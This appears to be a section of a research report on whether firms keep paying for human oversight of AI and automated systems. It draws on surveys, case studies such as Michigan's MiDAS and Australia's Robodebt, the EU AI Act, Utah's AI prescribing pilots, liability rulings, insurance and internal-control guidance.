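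The survey covered only cybersecurity safeguards, none of which involved checking what AI produced. Strong passwords and two-factor authentication were common, at 60% and 57%. Only 13% of firms regularly reviewed which staff could access their systems, 12% provided security training, and 7% had an outside expert assess their security at least once a year. Small firms seem to adopt protections that they can switch on and leave, and to skip those that regularly take up someone's time. Reviewing an agent's work also takes time regularly, although firms might take it more seriously because the agent's errors affect their daily business.

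The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, an earlier and more representative survey, covered over 5,000 small and mid-sized firms in seven countries in late 2024. At most a third of those using generative AI had prepared by training staff, setting internal guidelines or looking into the legal issues.

Few of these firms had cut jobs. Generative AI had made no difference to how many staff 83% of them needed, and had reduced the number at only 9%. But a third said it had reduced workloads, including the owner's own in one-person businesses, and 14% relied less on outside contractors. In a small firm, the labour that AI saves may be the owner's own time or the work of an outside bookkeeper. Neither would count as a lost job, but a firm that stops using a bookkeeper might also lose the bookkeeper's informal checks.

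### Thrift, or a lack of time and skill

Two explanations fit much of this evidence. Small firms may be saving money by doing without oversight they need. Or they may lack the time and skills for formal oversight, and mostly use AI for work the owner reads anyway.

The second explanation fits what small firms do with AI. In the representative OECD survey, firms used generative AI more for simple, one-off and trivial tasks than for complex, recurring and important ones. In Ireland, the Small Firms Association (2026) found that 92% of small businesses used generic AI tools and only 30% customised the technology. The main obstacles to adopting AI were a lack of technical expertise and a lack of time. In Britain, Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* (2026), a May survey of 1,320 firms, found that just 6% of small businesses had built AI into daily work throughout the firm,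 as reported in SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*.

Some owners also limit what they give to AI. An article by the Australian bank NAB (2026) describes two, Andrew Blair and Tim Gauci, who stress human oversight and have clear rules about which tasks they keep for themselves. Blair used AI to analyse the business's insurance, and it found a possible gap in the cover, which an owner can check by reading the policy or calling the insurer. These examples show how a firm might oversee AI without any of the procedures that surveys count, though two owners in a bank's article are not evidence of what most owners do.

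However, owners can't always judge what they read. Gauci said AI meant not having to pay an economist, a treasurer and a business strategist. In the OECD survey, 39% of firms that used generative AI and had a skill gap said the AI had helped fill the gap. If nobody at a firm knows how to do the work, the owner may read every word and still miss the errors, even if they never tried to save on oversight.

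The two explanations also overlap, because time an owner spends checking could be spent earning money. In the invoice example, a review takes just over two minutes and costs $1.50. If the owner could earn $80 an hour by serving customers instead, the same review would cost $3, and full review would be worthwhile only if an error cost at least about $188, rather than $94. An owner who tells a survey that there is no time to check may mean that checking isn't worth what it costs, and a researcher could reasonably classify that answer as either a lack of time or a way to save money.

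The surveys make one extreme version of the first explanation unlikely. Few British firms of any size said they checked nothing, and the smallest Australian organisations were as likely as the rest to have a way for people to intervene. Otherwise, the surveys don't show which explanation is right, because small firms would be expected to have fewer written procedures, less training and lower scores on an index of safeguards under either one.

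The explanations differ on what happens when the stakes rise. Owners' light oversight of AI is cause for alarm if they check payments as lightly as trivial drafts, but not if they save time on the drafts and check payments carefully. None of these surveys reported how much a firm checked each kind of task. Training could also help distinguish the explanations. If a government offered it to a random half of the small firms that applied, and those firms then caught more errors than the others in the same work, a lack of skill would be at least part of the problem. If they caught no more, a lack of time or an unwillingness to spend it would become more likely.

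The question will matter more as small firms move from writing tools to agents. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a blog post normally sees it before publishing it, so using the tool involves some checking. An agent with permission to pay invoices can finish the job without anyone opening them. A firm that relied on staff to check the work they requested would then need to set aside time for a separate review. Without one, oversight would fall even though nobody had decided to cut it.

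## Organisations that removed people and then found the errors

Auditors, courts and public inquiries have sometimes established what happened after an organisation removed human checks, whereas surveys record what people say about their checks. The important details in each case are what the organisation was trying to achieve, which checks it removed, what went wrong and how often, and what it put back. The two best-documented cases are government benefit schemes, which ran on fixed rules rather than AI agents. They are well documented because outsiders could force officials to open their files, which rarely happens to a firm.

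### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Its goals included better customer service, more accurate data and lower operating costs, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), a summary of a state audit. The agency was also short of money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), and the state's auditors thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. Saving on wages was at most one of several aims.

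The agency wanted the software to decide as much as possible by itself. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeals court ruling, says the software sent a questionnaire to claimants under suspicion. Certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to reply. Midpage (2019), summarising an earlier ruling in the dispute, adds that the questionnaire did not explain what had raised the suspicion, and that nobody reviewed the automatic findings between October 2013 and August 2015.

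University of Michigan (2019) describes a claimant named Russell, whom the software flagged as having been overpaid by $4,300. The software added the state's 400% penalty and 12% interest, which brought the bill to about $22,000, and then seized more than $10,000 without any human involvement.

When Michigan reviewed the fraud cases that the computer had decided, it found that 93% of the accusations were false, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2017). This is not the software's error rate across all claims. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed about 28,000 other fraud cases from the same period. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed about 47.5% of those reviewed so far that year.

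Staff were probably involved in this second group of cases, since the 93% covered the cases that the computer decided. If so, human involvement roughly halved the error rate but still left almost half of the accusations wrong. That would fit the evidence that people tend to accept the output of software.

Charette estimates in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that more than 34,000 people were wrongly accused, while Carr puts the number at about 40,000. The lower figure fits the two reviews if the computer alone decided about 22,000 cases, because 93% of 22,000 plus 47.5% of 28,000 is about 34,000.

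Checking the findings would have cost much less than compensating people for the errors. If an employee had spent an hour on each of those 50,000 findings, at $40 an hour, the checks would have cost $2 million. The state later agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 of the people affected, on top of refunds. The computer system itself cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan.

But the agency had little financial reason to look for these errors at the time, because false accusations brought in money. The fund that received fraud penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget (Michigan Public, 2016). Some of that growth came from correct findings, and some may have come before MiDAS. Even so, the agency could gain from an error, whereas a firm that leaves outsiders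 to bear part of its losses still bears the rest. In 2015 state officials still said that the system saved money and rooted out fraud (Michigan Public, *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*, 2015).

Some of the checking moved to the courts. FOX 17 (2016) reports that the number of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud. A business case that counted only the agency's own wages would have left out the judges' time and the time claimants took off work to attend hearings.

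In August 2015, after almost two years of automatic findings, the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases. FOX 17 (2016) reports that the agency promised to have employees double-check the software's findings from that autumn. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes how the settlement of a federal lawsuit later put the new practices in writing.

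### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In 2015 it approved a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Officials compared what people had told the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records, and spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

This method, called income averaging, fails for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half while earning nothing. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits, although every report was true. An expert who examined averaging for the later inquiry wrote in Austaxpolicy that it was especially unsuitable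 for students and people without standard full-time hours. According to Midpage, MiDAS also spread income over time, which led to many false accusations.

The scheme did not check what people had earned in each fortnight against evidence such as payslips. The Royal Commission that investigated it was struck that averaging income "without other evidence" could become the basis for government debts. In the preface to its report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the Commission also criticises the scheme's rushed start and how far public servants went to help ministers "on a quest for savings".

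Those savings were largely money that the government expected to collect from welfare recipients. Careful checking would have meant paying staff, but it would also have shown that many of the debts did not exist. Robodebt therefore provides little evidence on whether wanting to cut wages weakens oversight. It is better evidence that an organisation may avoid a check when the likely result would undermine its financial plan.

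Officials also bypassed checks before the scheme began. In early 2015 the Department of Social Services warned the department designing it that the law might have to change, according to Law Society Journal. The Royal Commission found that the proposal later sent to Cabinet was misleading. More review by lower-level staff would not have fixed the scheme's method, because it had no legal basis.

Tribunal members found the error once the scheme was running. They repeatedly ruled against income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the government kept using it. Similarly, the records of the failed agent runs described earlier often contained a warning that led to no change.

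The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average, according to The New Daily (2023). Mortgage Business reports that it raised debts against more than 400,000 people. These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate comparable to Michigan's 93%. Some people may have owed money, but the government could not lawfully prove it from averaged income alone.

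In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. The Conversation reported that averaging would continue but with additional "proof points", so the government was restoring the need for evidence. It agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the following year.

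Benefit claimants couldn't take their business elsewhere, so neither government faced the risk of losing customers that can restrain a firm.

### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026, many news outlets reported that Ford had rehired about 350 experienced engineers because AI had failed at quality control, but the company's own account is less dramatic.

In Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*, Ford vice president Charles Poon admitted that the company had been wrong to think it could get a high-quality product by introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements. Many veteran employees had left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve the AI tools. But his account describes an attempt to improve quality and does not show that Ford dismissed inspectors to save their wages.

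Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that Ford's hiring took three years and included people from suppliers as well as former employees. Ford said in a statement that it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent" (printed by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*). Ford (2026) puts the number for its vehicle engineering division at roughly 300.

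These engineers carry out oversight. Ford has freed them from daily production schedules, and they run compulsory weekly reviews to find design weaknesses before the factory builds anything. They also train junior staff and reprogram AI tools. Ford has kept the AI too, with more than 1,000 cameras checking parts such as hose connections in 33 plants. When a camera system finds a fault, a worker corrects it.

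Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg, and in 2025 it set a record for the most recalls by one carmaker in a year. If the 350 specialists each cost a hypothetical $200,000 a year, they would cover their own cost by reducing that recall bill by about 1.5%.

The recalls are a poor measure of what the AI missed, though. Faults can appear years after a car is designed, and a company that looks harder for faults will find more. ArcaMax reports that Ford had increased its monitoring for quality problems, and quotes a suggestion that rival carmakers might have problems they had not yet revealed.

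Ford's quality has since improved by at least one measure. In J.D. Power's survey of new-car buyers, Ford rose from about 15th among mainstream brands in 2023 to first in 2026, with 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than the year before. But Ford also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its engineering, supply and manufacturing operations, involved suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing. Infotainment improved most, and Ford credits software for that. The veterans may have helped a great deal, but these figures don't show how much.

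### When the missing people were doing the work

The evidence of a cost motive is clearer at Klarna, a Swedish payments company. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service, and that the result was lower quality (Fortune, 2025).

Klarna had said that its chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 agents. Gizmodo reports that Klarna's workforce fell from 3,800 to 2,000, while Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) gives a fall from 5,500 to 3,400. Siemiatkowski attributed the reduction to Klarna not replacing people who left.

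The later "rehiring" was also narrower than many headlines implied. A Klarna spokesperson told Fortune the company still did not replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which people logged in from home when needed. Siemiatkowski hoped these remote agents would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through contractors. The new agents were therefore not simply filling the jobs that had disappeared.

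Klarna mostly lacked good service from people, which is different from having people check the chatbot. The two overlap when a customer who gets a wrong answer asks for a person, because someone then has to handle the exception. Siemiatkowski promised that there would "be always a human if you want", which restores a way to challenge the chatbot, but only for customers who notice its mistake. Klarna admitted to lower quality but did not give an error rate.

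Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how much work there was when it announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. But staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising. The union says in *WIN* that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

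Even the bank's own figure looks too small to justify the cuts. At 38 hours a week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. If a call took ten minutes, 2,000 fewer calls would have saved the work of about nine people, or perhaps a dozen allowing for quiet periods. The bank may have expected calls to keep falling, or the bot to shorten the calls that remained.

The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed its decision. It apologised and told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The 45 employees could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

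The cuts left the bank short of people to answer calls. There is no sign that the 45 had been checking the bot's work, but oversight may still have suffered indirectly, since a team leader who is answering phones has less time to listen to calls handled by other staff or the bot.

When a firm has too few people to do the work, queues grow and managers notice within days. A shortage of people to check the work can go unnoticed for months, because the queue may disappear and everything can look better. The bank reversed its decision within weeks, while Michigan took almost two years.

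| Organisation | Main stated aims | Human work lost | What went wrong | What came back | Oversight or capacity? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | Lower costs, better service, less fraud | Review of fraud findings | 93% of the computer's accusations were false | Decisions by staff | Oversight |
| Australian government (Robodebt) | Recovering overpayments | Evidence of fortnightly earnings | A$750 million wrongly recovered | Evidence beyond averaging | Oversight |
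| Ford | Better quality | Veterans' knowledge | Costly recalls, with AI's share unknown | 300 to 350 specialists | Partly oversight |
| Klarna | Lower costs | Customer service by people | Lower quality, with no published error rate | Freelance agents | Mostly capacity |
| Commonwealth Bank | Changing staff needs after fewer calls | 45 customer service jobs, in a planned cut | Not enough people for the calls | The 45 jobs | Capacity |

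Two of the five cases clearly concern lost oversight, but neither involved a firm or an AI agent, and both organisations wanted to collect money. Klarna had the clearest motive to cut labour costs, but it mainly regretted the loss of service. None of the five cases combines an AI agent, a clear wish to save wages and a measured loss of human checking.

A company can reverse one job cut without changing its policy. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports further redundancies at the bank. In November 2026 the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced two days of questions in parliament about thousands of AI and offshore job cuts, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). Counting AI and offshore cuts together makes the effect on human oversight harder to judge, because a job moved overseas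 is still done by a person.

### What the rehiring surveys measured

Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources professionals in February 2026 who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. More than three-quarters said their organisation had laid people off because of AI or other technology, and 54.6% said the technology had needed more human oversight than they had expected.

This suggests that many firms left oversight out of their plans, but it doesn't show that they then failed to provide it. Careerminds describes them as "babysitting the technology", so somebody was doing the work, perhaps on top of another job.

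The percentage may also apply to a smaller group than it seems. Careerminds presents it among the reasons layoffs fell short of expectations, so it may have asked only people whose layoffs had disappointed them. About 78% reported less than complete success. If only they answered, about 43% of all respondents with AI-related layoffs had underestimated the oversight they needed.

Careerminds also says these companies felt the layoffs "weren't worth it", but its other results are less negative. Only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. Another 66.1% had successfully replaced some roles but not all, and 21.4% said AI had fully replaced the roles with no operational issues.

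The financial results have a similar problem. Careerminds states in a heading that 75% of organisations found that AI redundancies cost more than they saved, but it reports that only 30.9% lost money after rehiring, while 42.4% broke even and 26.7% came out ahead.

According to Careerminds, about 68% of companies had rehired for at least a quarter of the roles they cut. In another employer survey, by Orgvue, 32% of organisations that cut jobs expecting AI savings later rehired staff, HRTech Edge reports. The two surveys differ in their groups and questions, so the true share could be near either figure or neither. Careerminds sells support for laid-off workers and software for planning job cuts, and it recommends that software as the remedy.

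A firm may rehire employees for reasons other than reviewing the AI's work. It may need people to answer phones, as Commonwealth Bank did, or its sales may have grown. Researchers would have to ask what the rehired employees do to find out whether they are reviewers.

The research company Gartner has made the best-known forecasts. In September, Gartner (2026) predicted that 30% of employees laid off because AI replaced them "will need to be rehired" by 2029, often at a much higher cost. It warned that executives who use AI mainly to cut costs risk making reductions "that are too deep and too soon". Gartner's announcement gives no sample or calculation behind the 30%. The warning is about harm to innovation and competitiveness, not to the checking of AI's work. HRD's headline, *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*, applied the warning to companies that had already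 cut too far.

In an earlier forecast, made in February, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. This is consistent with the 30% figure, which is a share of jobs rather than companies. If ten companies each laid off 100 people and five of them later rehired 60 each, half of the companies would have rehired but only 30% of the jobs would have returned.

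Both forecasts depend on knowing which cuts AI caused. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, said in February that broader economic conditions had influenced most of the recent job cuts. A firm that blames AI for cuts it made because sales were falling may rehire when sales recover, and that rehiring would not show whether the AI needed human oversight.

### The successes nobody investigates

Royal Commissions investigate software only when something has gone wrong, so a collection of failures can't show how risky it is to remove human checks, even if every case is accurate.

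Suppose 1,000 organisations replace staff with software and 50 of them fail badly enough to make the news. Reporters find that 40 of the 50 had removed their human checks. That sounds damning, but it could happen in very different circumstances:

| | If most organisations drop their checks | If few do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations that dropped checks | 800 | 200 |
| Failures among them | 40 (5%) | 40 (20%) |
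| Organisations that kept checks | 200 | 800 |
| Failures among them | 10 (5%) | 10 (1.25%) |
| Share of failures that had dropped checks | 80% | 80% |

Dropping the checks makes no difference to the likelihood of failure in the first column, but makes failure 16 times as likely in the second. The news reports would look the same in both cases, so telling which column is closer to the truth would require data on the organisations that didn't fail.

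Undetected errors create the opposite bias. Michigan's errors came to light because the people the state accused had strong reasons to appeal. If an agent underpays a supplier by $20, the supplier may never notice, and a firm that has stopped reviewing payments won't notice either. So the worst cases of weak oversight may be missing from the news, along with the successes.

Press reports can also present an uncertain case as a failure. The title of OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes recalls to AI. But according to the database's note on one of the articles it collected, there was no indication that Ford's AI systems had caused harm or malfunctioned. A researcher who counted titles would record a failure that the evidence does not establish.

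A better study would begin with a list of adopters and follow all of them. It could start with Gartner's (2026) survey of 321 customer service leaders, conducted in September and October 2025. In that survey, 31%, or about 100, had made or were planning frontline layoffs in response to AI. Researchers could record which of the 321 leaders' firms kept human checks and compare the firms' errors a year later, including at firms that never appeared in the news.

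Apart from the RPA adopters that researchers visited, Klarna is the closest to a well-known success among firms that cut heavily, though newspapers also cite it as a warning. By early 2026 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, up from 700, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Human agents remained available, and Klarna planned to have them serve valued customers while AI handled easy questions.

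In its first month, Klarna's assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, about two-thirds of the total, and people handled the other million or more. If the assistant did the work of 700 agents, each agent would have had to finish about 20 conversations an hour, so many of the conversations must have been short and simple. Such conversations are a sensible place to begin automating, which may explain why Klarna could reduce its staff so far and still function.

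The evidence for this success is weak. The figures come from Klarna, and they measure how much work the assistant did, not how often it was right. Staff who are available to customers also don't necessarily check the assistant's answers. To show that it saved labour without losing oversight, Klarna would have to publish how many answers its staff reviewed, how many were wrong, and how many wrong answers customers found themselves.

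## What makes firms keep paying for oversight

A firm that could save money by dropping a review may still keep it if it must pay for more of the damage from errors, if a rule sets a minimum level of review, or if outsiders can see what it has dropped. In the earlier formula, liability raises L, the firm's loss from an uncaught error, and a rule can set s, the share of cases people review. Visibility works less directly, by making it harder for a manager to leave error losses out of the accounts.

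### What the EU's AI Act will require

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, a company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context.

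A firm that uses the system has separate duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the firm to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The firm must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how long a review should last or how many cases one person may handle. Article 14 specifies how many reviewers are needed only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 leaves firms free to organise their own resources.

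Many of the agents discussed so far fall outside these duties. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, deciding on promotions and dismissals, scoring people's credit, and pricing life and health insurance. It does not list paying invoices or answering customers. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

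The list does include AI that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, which was Robodebt's purpose. But the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to generate its outputs, so it might not cover a scheme like Robodebt, which ran on fixed rules.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. A European firm that adopts a recruitment agent in December 2026 therefore has almost a year before these rules require anyone to oversee it, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, already apply.

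### When the required person is nominal

A firm can't avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk rules just by adding a person. The European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. Under the draft, a system stays in the high-risk class even if a human is involved, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks job applicants, which is high-risk because recruiters rely heavily on its rankings, even though they can override them.

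Making sure that the person does anything useful is much harder. Suppose a firm assigns one trained recruiter, with full authority to overrule the software, to approve 2,000 rankings in an eight-hour day, or one about every 14 seconds. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the firm could reply that it has appointed a competent person and may organise its own resources.

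Many firms may not get even that far. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has ever rejected anything.

The Act's duty on automation bias has a similar weakness. It requires builders to enable awareness of the bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), but the 2010 research review described earlier found that training and instructions do not prevent it. A builder could display a warning on every screen and leave reviewers just as likely to accept a wrong answer.

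Regulators will also find it difficult to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle such requirements. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works by pressing it. To find out whether a reviewer would press it at the right moment, the inspector would need something like the planted errors described earlier, and would have to decide what share of them a reviewer must catch.

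### Utah's schedule for reducing review

A licensing authority can be more specific, because a firm needs its permission to begin. In October 2026 Utah started a one-year pilot in which software from a company called Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describe how the physicians' role shrinks:

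- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- Up to the 500th patient, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

In the second stage, a patient may have used the wrong cream for a day before anyone notices. That is tolerable partly because the state limited the harm the software can do. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it can choose only from pre-approved treatments.

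Nolla has a financial reason to want less review. Its service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician costs $150 an hour, two minutes of review costs $5, which is more than a month of the cheapest subscription. With a schedule, the company has to wait before reducing review, even when its budget is tight, and outsiders know how much review to expect.

The first two stages are long enough to find common errors but not rare ones. If physicians catch every error and find none among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. But a serious mistake that affects one patient in 5,000 has less than a 10% chance of occurring among the first 500. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in earlier real cases. At that rate, physicians would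 disagree with as many as 20 of the first 500 prescriptions, assuming one per patient. Reaching a certain number of patients is therefore not, by itself, a good reason to relax review, because it also matters what happens after a physician disagrees with the software.

Utah's earlier pilot shows that review can last longer than the headlines suggest. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used AI to handle prescription renewals for chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happened and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which could mean far more review. In June a practitioner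 still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

That review produced useful information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. Before the launch, Doctronic had told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The tasks differ, so the AI did not necessarily get worse, but a firm relying on the earlier figure might have concluded that it needed hardly any review.

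The 91% figure may also exaggerate the AI's mistakes. When the first physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Physicians therefore disagreed with each other in some cases, so a firm that counted every rejection as an AI error would overestimate p.

Doctronic must also report to the state every month, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. In April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, the law firm Hooper Lundy reports in *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

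TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, sees a risk that sellers will significantly change such tools after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. If a company replaces its model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews provide little evidence about the new one. A sensible review schedule would then return to an earlier stage.

### Who pays for the error

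Even where no rule sets how much review a firm must do, the risk of having to pay compensation may make review worthwhile. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal disagreed, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

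The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning makes it hard for a firm to blame its software. The effect on L depends on how many people claim. Suppose an error costs the firm in the invoice example $50 directly, and a successful claim costs it another $800. If the firm can't flag risky cases, full review becomes worthwhile once about 5.5% of uncaught errors lead to a successful claim. Most people would probably not go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, and many would never learn that the chatbot was wrong.

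Negligence law can produce the right amount of checking, at least in theory. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the US judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. This is the same as the rule for when a review pays, except that the loss includes harm to other people. If an agent's error does $150 of damage in total, a $1.50 review prevents $2.40 of losses on average, so a firm that skips it would be negligent under Hand's test. If the error does $50 of damage, the review prevents only $0.80, and the firm may reasonably skip it.

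To apply this test properly, a court would need to know the error rate and how many errors reviewers catch. It can more easily establish whether the firm had a reviewer at all. Fear of being sued might therefore lead a firm to hire a reviewer mainly to show a court that it had one, rather than to catch errors.

Courts are also deciding whether the seller of the software can be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, whose software employers used to screen applications. In July 2024 a US federal judge let the discrimination claims continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but did not find Workday liable. If courts start holding sellers responsible, sellers will have more reason to build good checks into their products, but customers who expect the seller to share liability may do less checking of their own.

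A regulator's permission doesn't necessarily remove a firm's liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), states that it is not an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek compensation under any law the agreement does not waive. Mello found Doctronic's contract unclear about who would be accountable if Doctronic's errors injured patients. Firms may take such uncertainty to mean that they won't have to pay.

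### What insurance does to the calculation

Insurance can weaken a firm's incentive to review AI agents' work. Suppose a firm bears the full $150 cost of each error and reviews everything because it can't flag risky cases. If an insurer pays 60% of every loss, the firm bears only $60, and a review that costs $1.50 saves it an average of only $0.96. The firm would stop reviewing unless the insurer made review a condition of cover or raised the premium as claims increased.

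Insurance exclusions give firms a reason to keep paying for oversight, because they leave the loss with the firm. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, so the exclusions matter more to a firm whose chatbot gives dangerous advice than to one whose agent pays the wrong supplier. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI, intended for policies that cover directors and professional services.

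An insurance exclusion changes a firm's behaviour only if the firm notices it. A large company has staff who read the renewal documents, while the owner of a fifteen-person firm may find out about the exclusion only after making a claim.

Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market that pay out if an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. To sell such a policy, an insurer has to measure how often the system is wrong, which gives someone outside the firm a financial interest in the error rate. It is unclear how often insurers also require people to review the output.

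### Internal controls and the project's budget

Even without a regulator or an insurer, a firm can make oversight visible to people who do not depend on the project's success. COSO, a US body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control, meaning the checks a firm uses to prevent fraud and error. Its guidance for software robots is by Eulerich, Gruene and Wood (2024), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation*, and builds on the research into RPA's drawbacks described earlier. Among other things, it recommends that firms:

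- keep an accurate list of all robots that run unattended
- make sure that a new robot does not weaken or bypass an important existing check
- log exceptions and errors, and raise an alert when, for example, a robot runs for too long
- stop the people who write and test a change from also putting it into use
- keep records that let auditors retrace what each robot did
- have a plan for continuing the work if a robot fails

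The second of these might have helped O2, whose clerks had been catching duplicate orders without anyone calling it a control. The alerts would have helped less, because the robot that shipped the extra iPhones ran normally. An agent that misreads an invoice may also finish on time and leave a complete log. A firm applying this guidance to agents would therefore also need to check regularly that their output was right.

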